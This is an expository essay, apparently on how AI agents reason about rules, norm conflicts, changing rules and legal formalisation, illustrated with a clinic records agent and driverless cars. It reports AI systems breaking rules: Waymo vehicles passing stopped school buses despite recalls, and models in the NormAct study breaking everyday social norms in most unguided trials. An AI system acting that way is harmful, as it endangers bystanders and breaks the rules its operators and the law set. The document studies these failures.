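If a rule against emailing files to strangers has a weight of 50 and a late log entry has a weight of 1, an agent should email a file to a stranger to avoid 51 late entries. Many people would object that the rule was meant to forbid the email however many late entries it would prevent.

The objection is most serious when the agent weighs violations against its other goals. The utilitarian rescuer subtracts hazard exposure from a score that awards 100 points per rescue, so it enters a hazard zone whenever the gain is large enough. Tummala and Inclezan's emergency mode goes further and would accept any number of ordinary penalty points to save one unit of time. Engesser and Ciabattoni's method avoids this problem because it counts only violations, so an option that breaks no rule always beats one that does. It still trades violations against each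 other, but an agent has to compare violations somehow when every option breaks a rule.

Hatschka and colleagues limit trade-offs between norms by ranking them in levels, so that no number of violations at a lower level can outweigh one at a higher level. Weights can do the same if the agent can break each norm only once. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8, each norm outweighs all the lesser ones combined. But if the agent can break a minor norm repeatedly, the total will eventually exceed any fixed weight. The drawback of levels is that a trivial breach of a higher norm outweighs any amount of harm from violations at lower levels. If privacy ranked above prompt treatment, the agent would have to delay a hundred patients to avoid revealing one patient's appointment time. It seems better to put norms on different levels only when their importance is incomparable, and to use weights within each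 level.

Hard limits rule out some options entirely. Tummala and Inclezan assign 50 points to any violation that endangers people and reject every plan that contains one. This works as long as there is always a safe option, such as stopping the car. If every plan endangers someone, the planner returns nothing, and doing nothing may be the worst choice. For such cases, they let the agent's controllers replace the limit with an instruction to minimise harm to people before anything else.

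The agent can also ask a person. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, propose that a machine should give reasons when it refuses a request, and they set out when the user may overrule it:

| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It would endanger the user | Yes |
| It would endanger others | No |
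| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is illegal, unethical or antisocial | Yes |
| It would be inefficient | In an emergency |

To overrule an agent's refusal based on a norm, the user must understand that the action will violate the norm and accept liability for it. The override changes who is responsible for the violation, but the act remains forbidden. Slavkovik and colleagues don't let users overrule a refusal that protects bystanders, because bystanders can't consent to the risk. The same reasoning should apply to many illegal acts. If a patient has objected to sharing a file, for example, a doctor can't replace the patient's consent by accepting liability.

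Asking also takes time, and the records agent has only 40 seconds between the start of maintenance and its deadline, so it needs a default in case nobody answers. If writing during maintenance could corrupt the log, the agent should write the entry late, because the clinic can correct a late entry more easily than a damaged log.

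## What happens when the rules change while the agent is acting?

Suppose the records agent opens a file at 9:59:50 and has 60 seconds to write the log entry, so the entry is due by 10:00:50. At 10:00:30, before the agent has written it, the clinic's managers cut the limit to 30 seconds. Under the new limit, the entry was due at 10:00:20, ten seconds before the change. Whether the agent is already late depends on what kind of change the managers made.

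### Forms of norm change

Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Change*, set out the main legal terms, though usage varies between countries:

- **Enactment** adds a rule.
- **Derogation** removes one or more rules. It is explicit if it names them, and implicit if a new rule contradicts them.
- **Abrogation** removes a whole statute, usually because a new one replaces it.
- **Annulment** cancels a rule's effects, for example because a court finds that whoever made the rule had no authority to do so.

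An amendment like the clinic's removes one rule and enacts another. Derogation and abrogation, or "repeal" for short, usually affect only what happens after the repeal, but annulment can apply retroactively from the day the rule was made.

A rule can also keep some of its effects after it stops being valid. Courts may still apply a repealed rule to events that happened before the repeal. Conversely, a government may suspend a rule that remains valid, such as part of its labour law during a pandemic.

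*Changing Legal Systems*, a two-part 2008 paper by Governatori and Rotolo, gives an example where it matters whether a rule is annulled or repealed. A 2006 rule classes anyone with an income under €5,000 as needy, and another gives needy people free council housing. In 2007 the legislature removes the first rule, lowers the limit to €3,000 and grants needy people medical aid. If the removal is an annulment, someone who earned €4,000 in 2006 loses the right to housing. If it is a repeal, jurists may argue that this person keeps the housing but no longer counts as needy, and so can't claim medical aid.

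### Rules that survive their own deletion

Deleting a sentence from a rule book doesn't always remove the norm it expresses. Imagine that the clinic's rule book says the following:

1. The agent must log every access to a file.
2. Printing a file counts as accessing it.
3. The agent must log every printout.

If the managers delete the third sentence, the agent must still log printouts, because the other two sentences imply that duty. To end it, the managers must remove one of those two sentences or write an exception, and logic doesn't determine which.

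Enacting a rule can cause the same problem. In an example from Maranhão and colleagues, one rule makes Brasília the capital of Brazil and another requires the federal administration to be in the capital. A new rule then requires the administration to be in Rio de Janeiro. The new rule is consistent with each old rule alone, but not with both together. The legislature could keep either old rule, or neither.

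Carlos Alchourrón, who wrote *Normative Systems* with Bulygin, studied this problem with David Makinson, later one of the designers of input/output logic. Their work with Peter Gärdenfors led in 1985 to what is now called AGM theory, after their initials. It has three operations on a set of sentences:

- **Expansion** adds a sentence and everything that then follows.
- **Contraction** removes enough for a given sentence no longer to follow.
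- **Revision** adds a sentence after first contracting the set to make room for it.

To contract a set, we find the largest subsets that don't imply the unwanted sentence, select one or more of them, and keep what the selected subsets have in common. In the Brazilian example, the unwanted sentence is that the administration must be in Brasília. The largest subsets that don't imply it each contain one of the two old rules. Selecting one subset keeps its rule, while selecting both keeps nothing, because they have no rule in common. These are the legislature's three options, and the theory leaves the selection to whoever uses it. (The original theory applies to sets that already contain all their consequences. Applying the method to a bare list of rules, as here, is known as base revision.)

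*Logics for Legal Dynamics* (Governatori and Rotolo, 2015) credits legal change with inspiring AGM theory, now best known as an account of how people should change their beliefs. After a repeal, a checker should test whether the norm still follows from the remaining norms, rather than whether its text is still there.

The theory fits law less well when it operates on conclusions instead of rules. Governatori and Rotolo consider a rule that people with high incomes pay the top tax rate, together with the fact that Nino has a high income. The conclusions are that Nino has a high income and that he pays the top rate. If we contract this set to remove his high income, the top rate remains as an unconditional conclusion. Rebuilding the rules from what is left gives a law that charges the top rate whatever a person earns, even though we only corrected the evidence in one case.

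Base revision avoids this because it works on the rules themselves. Deleting a rule is a reasonable model of annulment, but it also deletes the effects that a repeal should leave in place. Base revision also has no natural way to represent retroactive changes. However, *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory* (Rotolo, 2010) later showed that base revision can capture significant aspects of both repeal and annulment under some restrictions.

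### Two time lines

In the second part of *Changing Legal Systems*, Governatori and Rotolo add time to defeasible logic. Their model keeps every version of the rule book and uses two time lines. The first records what the rule book contained on a given day, and the second records when each rule is in force according to a given version. A retroactive change creates a new version that revises which rules were in force in the past, and leaves the old versions unchanged. For example, the March version may treat a rule as having lapsed on 1 January, while the February version still has it in force throughout January.

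The version of a rule that applies can change the outcome even when the facts stay the same. In one tax example, a rule in force from 1 January sets a top rate of 50% for anyone whose taxable income exceeds $100,000. An employee passes that threshold on 4 January. On 15 February the legislature cuts the rate to 30%. Her top rate is 50% if she files her return on 20 January, but 30% if she files after 15 February.

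In a simplified form of their notation, $(r : a \Rightarrow b)^{t}@t'$ means that in the version of the rule book at $t'$, rule $r$ is in force from $t$ and derives $b$ from $a$. The two kinds of removal replace the rule's content:

- Repeal gives $(r : \bot)^{t}@t'$. The rule stays in the book, but from $t$ it can't produce new effects. Conclusions that it has already produced can carry over into the new version.
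- Annulment gives $(r : \emptyset)^{t}@t'$. The rule has no content from $t$, and the logic withdraws its conclusions and everything that depends on them.

Annulling a rule does not remove a conclusion that has other support. Suppose the agent has to notify a supervisor because it missed a log entry required by the audit rule, and a separate rule requires it to notify the supervisor whenever it opens a file at night. If the managers annul the audit rule, the duty to write the entry disappears. The duty to notify also disappears, unless the agent opened a file at night. A checker can work this out only if it has recorded which rules and events each duty depends on.

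### Permission as partial repeal

A new permission can also remove part of an existing rule. *Norm-system revision* (Stolpe, 2010) extends AGM theory from sentences to norms by replacing classical logic with input/output logic, so that derogation corresponds to contraction and amendment corresponds to revision.

Stolpe used derogation to explain permission in *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010). Under Makinson and van der Torre's definitions, an explicit permission that contradicts the duties in a rule book makes the whole book inconsistent. Stolpe instead gives the permission priority and cuts back the duties until the contradiction is gone. If the clinic bans sending files outside and then permits it in emergencies, the permission in effect repeals the ban for emergencies and leaves the rest of it in force. Stolpe replaces static positive permission with "exemption"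 and dynamic positive permission with "antithetic permission".

This is a convincing account of deliberate exceptions, but it seems riskier as a general policy for a checker. If the managers ban printing but forget that an old rule permits it, giving priority to permissions would let the old rule override the ban.

### Adding a norm to a running system

*A Dynamic Logic of Norm Change* (Knobbout, Dastani and Meyer, 2016) treats a new norm as an operation on a transition system. Its simpler kind of norm has a condition, a violation marker and a set of repair actions. Adding the norm makes two copies of every state. In the "active" copies, the marker is true wherever the condition holds. A repair action moves the system to the "repaired" copies, where the norm has no effect.

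One example is a railway station that adds a norm forbidding anyone to be inside until they have bought a subscription. A traveller who is outside at that moment can buy a subscription and then enter lawfully, but one who is already inside is immediately in violation without having done anything.

Another kind of norm also has trigger actions and takes effect only after one of them. For instance, the station might rule that entering without checking in puts a traveller in violation until they leave. Adding such a norm never changes the status of the current state, so it doesn't apply to travellers who entered earlier. The clinic's managers could word their new deadline either way. A rule against any state in which a file has been open for 30 seconds without an entry applies to files that are already open, while a rule triggered by opening a file applies only to files opened later.

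The logic writes $[n]\varphi$ for "after adding norm $n$, $\varphi$ holds". Knobbout and colleagues prove that a computer can decide whether any such formula is valid, because every formula about adding norms can be rewritten as one about the original system. They also show that the order in which norms are added matters. Suppose one norm makes every unlogged access a violation, and another imposes a fine wherever there is a violation. Adding them in that order leads to fines for unlogged accesses, but adding them in reverse doesn't, because the norm about fines marks only the states that were already violations when it was added.

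In real rule books, a standing rule that fines every violation would normally also cover violations of rules made later, so a checker should keep such a rule and reapply it after each change.

Knobbout and colleagues leave deadlines to future work, but Alechina, Dastani and Logan include them in *Reasoning about Normative Update*, where they treat a deadline as a condition on the system's state.

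### An entry that is due when the deadline changes

The records agent opened the file ten seconds before 10:00, and its entry was due 50 seconds after 10:00. Rezevska, in *The Temporal Effect of Legal Norms*, distinguishes future, immediate and retroactive force. If the 30-second rule has future force, it applies only to files that the agent opens after the change. If it has immediate force, it also applies to pending entries from the moment of the change. If it has retroactive force, it applies as if it had been in effect when the agent opened the file.

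The deadline also depends on when the managers make the change. The table compares a change at second 10 with the one at second 30:

| Which deadline applies? | Change at second 10 | Change at second 30 | What the checker must record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old deadline | 50 | 50 | The due time fixed when the file was opened |
| New deadline, counted from opening the file | 20 | 20 (already past) | When the agent opened the file, and when the rule changed |
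| New deadline, counted from the change | 40 | 60 | When the rule changed, and which entries were pending |
| Transitional rule: the old deadline or 30 seconds after the change, whichever is earlier | 40 | 50 | The old due time, and when the rule changed |

Keeping the old deadline is the simplest option, because the checker stores a due time and never has to revise it. This works well for duties that last a minute. For a duty to keep files for six years, it would leave some files under the old rule for years after the managers had replaced it.

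Counting the new deadline from when the file was opened can put an agent in violation without giving it a chance to comply. If the managers want this, the checker should record that the change came after the new deadline had passed, so that an auditor doesn't blame the agent. Counting from the change avoids that problem, but in the third column the stricter rule oddly gives the agent ten seconds more than it had before.

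The transitional rule seems the best default. It never extends the old deadline, and it gives the agent 30 seconds' notice unless the entry was already due sooner. If nobody has specified which answer applies and the log is open, the agent can mostly avoid the question by writing the entry immediately.

Sometimes a rule change leaves the agent unable to comply. Suppose the log is under maintenance until second 45 and the managers shorten the deadline for entries at second 10. The agent could have met the old deadline of 50, but it can't lawfully meet the transitional deadline of 40. The change has the same effect as a technician extending the maintenance, so it should go through the same accountability check. If the change fails the check, the checker can warn the managers or keep the old deadline for entries already pending.

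The managers might also abolish the audit rule while the entry is pending. The agent may still owe the entry if they repeal the rule, but not if they annul it. The new text of the rule book is the same in both cases, so the checker needs a record of which operation the managers performed. *Towards runtime support for norm change from a monitoring perspective*, by Gómez-Sebastià, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, lists four operations that a running monitor should support: enactment for the future, retroactive enactment, abrogation (repeal) and annulment.

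### Checking again before acting

Whether an action is permitted depends on the rules and facts at a particular time. An agent that plans at 9:50 to print a patient's file at 10:00 may find that managers banned printing at 9:55, that the patient has objected, or that one of its own earlier actions has triggered a conflicting duty. A familiar source of errors in computer security is a program that checks a condition and acts on the result after the condition has stopped being true.

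The check at planning time is still useful, because it prevents the agent from starting plans that the rules already forbid. But the agent needs another check immediately before each action. To save time, the checker could label each verdict with the version of the rule book and the facts it relied on, and repeat the full check only if either has changed. It should also block rule changes for the instant between the final check and the action.

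By the time an agent checks its permissions a second time, it may be too late to undo earlier steps. Suppose the agent opens a file to send it to a hospital, and right afterwards the managers withdraw permission to send files. The agent must abandon the plan, but it still has to log that it opened the file. Before approving a plan with several steps, a checker should therefore determine whether the agent could stop after each step and still meet the duties it had taken on by then.

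### Instructions given over time

Sometimes rules change because one person keeps adding to earlier instructions. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, May 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells an agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband which prescriptions she takes. When she has children, she says it must share her health conditions with them.

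The method stores each instruction with its time, its condition, the behaviour it concerns and whether that behaviour is obligatory, optional or impermissible. It never edits or deletes an old instruction, and it works out what Karli currently permits each time the agent needs to know, so the answer can't become outdated between checks.

The designer first chooses a closure rule. Olson and colleagues recommend "forbidden unless allowed" for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, and "allowed unless forbidden" for simple ones such as walking. Under the stricter default, the agent may do something if an instruction that applies in the current situation permits it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that also applies can defeat it in two ways:

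- The prohibition came later and covers everything that the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything that the permission covers. In this case it doesn't matter which came first.

A permission overrides a prohibition only if the permission came later and the prohibition covers every action it permits. The same rule resolves conflicts under the looser default, and the two defaults differ only where no instruction applies.

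Four theorems give the results for the types of conflict that Ross distinguished:

| Karli's instructions | Which came later? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Don't share my records; you may tell my husband my prescriptions | The permission | The permission creates an exception |
| You must tell my children my health conditions; don't share my records | The prohibition | The prohibition cancels the earlier instruction completely |
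| You may share my records; don't tell my husband my prescriptions | Either | The prohibition creates an exception |
| You may share my records; don't upset my husband | Either | The prohibition wins where the two overlap |

A later instruction therefore doesn't always override an earlier one. If Karli forbids the agent to tell her husband her prescriptions and later says that it may share all her records, the narrower ban still applies. To lift it, she has to mention the prescriptions or her husband specifically enough for the new permission to fall within the ban. This may annoy her if she meant to remove every restriction. It still seems the right policy for private information, since she can correct a refusal with one more sentence but can't take back a disclosure.

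A drawback of these definitions is that the way an instruction is translated from English can determine what the agent may do. The definitions compare how broad two instructions are by their behaviours alone, not their conditions. Suppose Karli says "don't share my records at night" and later says "you may share my records". If the software stores "sharing at night" as the behaviour, the ban is narrower than the permission and stays in force. If it stores "sharing" as the behaviour and "at night" as the condition, both instructions concern the same behaviour, so the later permission overrides the ban even at night.

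### The SocialBot experiment

Olson and colleagues built the method into SocialBot, a dialogue agent that people use through Microsoft Teams. Users can tell it what they like or dislike, say who may learn this, and ask about other users' preferences. When Jan asks what Karli likes, SocialBot looks up Karli's preferences and checks whether her instructions permit it to share them with Jan. It treats sharing as forbidden unless she has allowed it. SocialBot replies that it doesn't know if it has no preference on record, or that it can't say if it has one but may not share it.

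These two replies leak some information, because "I can't say" reveals that there is something to conceal. The leak hardly matters for soft drinks, but a clinic's agent should give the same reply in both cases when someone asks whether a patient has a particular disease.

To test SocialBot, Olson and colleagues generated 1,536 short dialogues covering every combination of conflicts, preferences, instructions and questions in their design. In each, one user states two preferences and gives two instructions, then another user asks a question. In one dialogue, Plato likes juice and soda, forbids sharing his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits sharing his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct reply is that SocialBot can't say. Both instructions apply to telling Socrates about juice, and the prohibition takes precedence even though it came first.

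SocialBot gave the correct reply in all 1,536 dialogues. Olson and colleagues compared this with choosing at random among five possible replies, which is a very low bar. A program that always followed the latest relevant instruction would have been a more informative comparison, and it would have told Socrates about the juice. The perfect score is good evidence that the software interprets these sentences and applies the method correctly. But Olson and colleagues wrote the correct answers themselves, so the score doesn't establish that people who give such instructions would want those results. They are collecting conversations with real users, which could help settle this.

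Two other limits matter more for an agent with duties. The method follows one person's instructions at a time, so it can't weigh Karli's wishes against her husband's. It also treats duties only as permissions. When Karli says that the agent *must* tell her children about her health, the agent may carry out a plan to tell them, but nothing makes it form one, so it could pass every check without ever telling them. If the clinic used this method for its audit rule, the agent would be allowed to write each log entry, but the clinic would need a separate record of pending duties to make sure that it did.

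## How do real laws and social norms differ from a formal rule set?

The clinic's rules are short, and nobody disputes what counts as opening a file or writing a log entry. Most laws are longer and vaguer, and many social norms are unwritten. A program from the 1980s showed that a formal version of a real law can still be useful.

### A statute as a program

The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. Researchers at Imperial College London translated a large part of it into Prolog, a programming language that derives conclusions from facts and if–then rules. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, begin with the Act's first clause. Someone born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force is a citizen if, at the time of birth, their father or mother is a citizen or is settled there. In simplified notation:

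$$\text{citizen}(x) \leftarrow \text{born}(x, \text{UK}, t) \land t \geq t_0 \land \text{parent}(z, x) \land \text{qualifies}(z, t)$$

Here $t_0$ is the date the Act came into force. Two more rules define "qualifies", one for parents who are citizens and one for parents who are settled. To decide whether Peter is a citizen, the program replaces each defined concept with its definition until it reaches plain facts, such as his place of birth. It then prompts the user for those facts.

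The translation exposed some omissions in the Act. For example, it doesn't state when a person becomes a citizen, so the programmers assumed this happens at birth or, for an abandoned baby, on the day someone finds the child. They found fewer such problems than they had expected. They also argued that drafters could use a program like this to test a law's consequences before it takes effect.

This is good evidence that a computer can apply a statute, but the Act was a favourable choice because it is mostly definitions, is fairly self-contained, and had no court decisions complicating it when the work began in 1983. Sergot and colleagues stressed that they were applying rules mechanically, not simulating legal reasoning.

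*The Legal Applications of Logic Programming* (Tiscornia, 1995) mentions several later projects, mostly European, including Esplex in Florence. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) describes a system by Bhuiyan that encodes Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic. Bhuiyan simulated overtaking scenarios to test whether the system could tell when overtaking was safe, and had domain experts interpret the simulations. Expert review matters whether an engineer or a language model translates the rules, because a program that omits one exception will still run and give plausible answers.

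The Nationality Act program also treats a statement as false if it can't establish that it's true, as COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, points out. This is reasonable when a statute lists every case in which something holds. It is riskier for the clinic's rule against sending a file if the patient has objected. A checker built this way would conclude that a patient had not objected whenever it found no objection on record, even if the patient had objected in a letter that nobody scanned.

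### No vehicles in the park

The Act doesn't define some phrases it uses, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumes that they apply and qualifies its answer. For example, it concludes that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, which somebody still has to judge.

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gives the classic example of a rule with unclear scope, one that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart held that rules have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertainty. Hart later called this feature open texture.

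Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even core cases can be uncertain. Suppose some local patriots want to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is as clear an example of a vehicle as a car is. But as Schauer explains, Fuller doubted that this truck counted as a vehicle under the rule, and thought we could find out only by asking what the rule was for.

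It seems better for a checker to treat the truck as a vehicle, which it obviously is, and accept that the rule gives a bad result in this case. An agent that ignored a rule whenever it thought the rule's purpose didn't apply could reason its way out of almost any prohibition. A robot guarding the park should keep the truck out until someone with authority lets it in.

On either view, someone has to classify the facts before a checker can use the rule. Suppose the clinic forbids its agent to send a patient's file outside. Someone must decide whether a one-paragraph summary counts as the file, and whether a doctor who works from home is outside the clinic. If those answers are wrong, the checker can give the wrong result even when its logic is flawless. If a rule has five conditions and a classifier judges each correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only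 about 90% of the time.

An agent can sometimes avoid the uncertain cases. Under Dutch traffic law, a driver must stop at a yellow light unless the car is so close that stopping isn't reasonably possible. Engineers can pick a braking distance that satisfies any sensible reading of "reasonably possible" and have the car stop whenever it has that much room, so they don't have to find the phrase's exact limit.

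Staying well within one rule's limit doesn't work if it means breaking another rule. Google once capped its self-driving cars at 25 mph in 35 mph zones for safety. Police in California stopped one that was holding up a long queue at 24 mph, because state law forbids driving so slowly as to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic". The cap kept the car well below the speed limit, but made it unclear whether the car was complying with the rule against impeding traffic.

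### Where the law has gaps

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in 1979 that the law has gaps where its language is indeterminate, or where its rules conflict and nothing settles which prevails. In his view, it has no gap where it is silent, because an act that the law gives no reason against is legally permitted. Treating every unclear case as one that the rules don't cover, and letting the closure rule decide it, therefore mistakes these gaps for silence.

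The clinic has an example of each situation:

| Situation | Example | Is it a gap, for Raz? | What the checker should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules are silent | No rule mentions printing | No | Apply the closure rule |
| The language is indeterminate | A summary may or may not count as a file | Yes | Ask someone to classify it |
| The rules conflict | The agent must both erase a file and keep it | Yes | Report the conflict and ask for a ruling |

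When the law is silent on an act, Raz considers the act permitted only in the weak sense that no rule forbids it, so a designer may still choose "forbidden unless allowed" for an agent. His distinction between silence and indeterminate language is useful because it limits the designer's default to cases of silence. Otherwise, under "allowed unless forbidden", the agent could send out the summary merely because nobody had settled what "file" means. When language is indeterminate, the agent should usually wait for someone with authority to decide, as it should with an unresolved conflict.

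### Unwritten exceptions and tolerated breaches

Laws also have exceptions that nobody has listed. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* cites a study by Prakken of the challenges that Dutch traffic law creates for AI. That law contains many explicit exceptions, which are easy to formalise. Drivers must keep to the right, but not in a motorway traffic jam, and not if a police officer directs them elsewhere. An engineer can add the condition "and there is no exception" to the rule about keeping right, and then define the exceptions:

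$$\text{exception} \leftrightarrow (\text{jam} \lor \text{order})$$

This formula wrongly treats the list as complete. Another article of Dutch law forbids anyone to endanger or impede traffic, and it overrides the detailed rules whenever following them would be dangerous. More generally, a driver may break a criminal provision if that is necessary to protect a legitimate interest, for example by driving carefully through a red light to get a wounded person to hospital. Adding "danger" and "necessity" to the formula makes it more accurate, but the checker then has to recognise both, and these terms are as open-textured as "vehicle".

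Courts can also find exceptions that no statute mentions. In a well-known American case, a man who had killed his grandfather claimed his inheritance. The inheritance rules contained no exception for murderers, but the court rejected his claim on the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrongdoing.

Some breaches of the law are widely tolerated but still illegal. Drivers in a queue may all be travelling slightly above the limit, or someone may cross a solid line to get round a stationary van when nothing is coming. Most people accept this, and a car that never crossed the line might be stuck behind the van for hours. A checker should still report such acts as violations. If a company wants its cars to cross the line, it should adopt that as an explicit policy and take responsibility for it, so that the formal rules remain an accurate account of the law.

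It is also hard to tell which breaches people tolerate. How often drivers break a rule is poor evidence of whether people tolerate it. In January 2026, for example, six vehicles in Austin, Texas, including a driverless Waymo, passed a school bus that was loading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An agent that learned its norms by watching the other five vehicles would have learned to pass stopped school buses, which Texas forbids.

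### Driverless cars and school buses

The Austin incident was one of a series. Under Texas law, drivers must stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

Waymo's explanation appears in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator. The software was also designed not to impede priority vehicles, which include school buses. A release from August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car stopped for a school bus could conclude that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle and should move. Neither the traffic law nor the priority-vehicle feature was new. The software misjudged the facts, so it applied a norm that wasn't relevant and ranked that norm above the duty to stay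 stopped.

The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it installed an update that kept cars from prioritizing getting out of the way over their duty to stay stopped. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the changes had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. But the Austin school district reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had updated the software. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), the regulator's 24 November email to Waymo, mentions 19 documented incidents in the city.

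The January incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then asked a remote human assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past. Changing how the car ranked two norms couldn't have prevented this, because the assistant misclassified the facts. Asking a person is often the right way to handle an unclear case, but the person can be wrong. Here the car could have compared the answer with its own sensor data and stayed stopped if they disagreed.

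On 9 November 2026 the regulator opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the recall had fixed the defect. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that most of the incidents occurred after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

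A checker has to determine whether a particular action is permitted, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers can't establish. Passing fewer stopped buses than humans do may be a good reason to allow driverless cars, but it doesn't make any particular pass lawful.

### Who counts as a parent, and who can say yes

Many legal norms don't directly oblige, forbid or permit anything. Some create a status, such as owner, guardian or citizen, on which other norms depend. Others give people powers. Hart's examples were the rules for making contracts and wills. *Legal Positivism*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes these rules as letting people create, modify and end rights and duties. Such rules aren't restrictions backed by a threat. Someone who signs a will without the required witnesses has failed to make a valid will, but hasn't done anything forbidden.

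A checker can't determine a status from the physical facts alone. Sergot and colleagues found this with the word "parent". Under the Nationality Act, a woman counts as the mother of all her children, but a man counts as the father only of his legitimate ones. A child can become legitimate when the parents later marry, so the programmers had to replace "$z$ is a parent of $x$" with "$z$ is a parent of $x$ on date $t$" and revise every rule that used it. The program's answer could be wrong if nobody had told it about the marriage.

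Powers matter most to a permission check when someone waives a duty. Suppose the clinic's agent may send a file $f$ outside if someone entitled to consent has done so. In the notation for defeasible permissions:

$$\text{consents}(y, f) \land \text{entitled}(y, f) \Rightarrow_P \text{send}(f)$$

If a patient's daughter writes that the agent may send her mother's file to a specialist, the agent has a message of consent, but whether the daughter can give that consent depends on whether her mother has authorised her or a court has appointed her as guardian. A checker that looked only for a message of consent would let anyone waive anyone else's privacy. The patient can consent to sharing the file, but presumably can't release the agent from logging the access, since the log also protects the clinic and other patients.

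Having a power also differs from having permission to use it. Suppose the clinic tells a purchasing agent not to spend more than £500 on an order, and the agent orders £800 of bandages. The agent has broken its instructions, but the contract may still bind the clinic if the supplier had no reason to know about the limit. Because a forbidden order may still have legal effect, a checker needs to block it before the agent sends it.

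Officials can use powers to create duties at short notice. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let local emergency officials temporarily ban driverless cars from an area. Cars outside may not enter, and manufacturers must "direct their fleets to leave the identified areas within two minutes" of receiving the message. This summary of the rules doesn't make clear whether the instruction must go out within two minutes or the cars must be gone by then. An engineer would have to settle this before a checker could work out whether a car stuck behind a fire engine can still meet its duty.

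### How officials change a rule

A court ruling can change what a rule requires without changing its text. One Dutch regulation requires drivers making special manoeuvres, such as reversing or changing lanes, to give way to all other traffic. This conflicted with the general rules on priority, and no statute ranked one above the other. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the regulation on special manoeuvres prevails. A checker that compared the texts from before and after the ruling would find no difference, so it also needs a record of the ruling, stored as a dated priority between the two rules.

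Most court rulings are hard to turn into formal rules. Under Dutch law, the owner of a motor vehicle that injures a pedestrian or cyclist is liable unless the accident was due to force majeure, meaning circumstances beyond the owner's control. Courts almost never accept this defence. They expect drivers to anticipate that cyclists may ride without lights and that pedestrians may suddenly cross the road. The owner can therefore be liable even if the car obeyed every traffic rule. These decisions don't give engineers a clear rule to encode, but they do mean that a car passing a bus stop should often drive below the speed limit.

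Enforcement also depends on institutions that may not have adapted to new technology. Popular Science's *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* describes how police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo in 2025 after it made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't issue a ticket because there was no human driver, although the U-turn was just as illegal as it would have been with one.

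California has since created a notice of noncompliance, which police can issue to the manufacturer. *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires the manufacturer to forward each notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer reports a danger to others. This works like a triggered duty, with receipt of the notice as the trigger. A manufacturer that misses the deadline may lose its permit. But an officer can deliver a notice by leaving it with the registration papers in an empty car, and a checker can't compute the deadline without knowing whether the manufacturer receives the notice then or when an employee finds it.

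Official documents even give different start dates for the procedure. The DMV gives 1 July 2026, while the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) gives 1 January. Garcia's *Calif. AV Notices Reshape Crash Data Preservation, Discovery* (2026) supports the July date. According to the Assembly's paper, a notice carries no specified penalty, and it is unclear what the DMV may do in response to one. Popular Science reports that regulators will consider the notices when deciding whether a company keeps its permit.

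The DMV's new powers include restrictions on a single company. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state after they repeatedly entered construction zones. The ban lasts until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, and it applies even to cars that were not involved in the incidents. No traffic rule changed that day, so a checker that held only the general traffic code would still have permitted Waymo's driverless cars to use freeways.

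### Norms that nobody states

Social norms often have no text to encode and no official to interpret them, so an agent has to notice for itself when one applies. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models do this, using 550 simulated scenes covering eleven everyday tasks such as crossing a road, waiting in a queue and borrowing a shared object. In each scene, a model receives a first-person view, an ordinary goal and a list of available actions, and then writes a plan. The model can achieve the goal with or without breaking a relevant norm. For example, it can reach the other side of a road by walking straight across or by using the crosswalk.

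Three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) attempted every scene under three conditions, for 1,650 trials per condition. The instructions didn't mention norms in the first condition, named a broad category such as traffic rules in the second, and stated the specific rule in the third. A plan that broke the norm at any step counted as a violation, even if it reached the goal.

Without guidance, the models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. In 779 of the 1,650 trials, they reached the goal and broke the norm. Guidance helped considerably:

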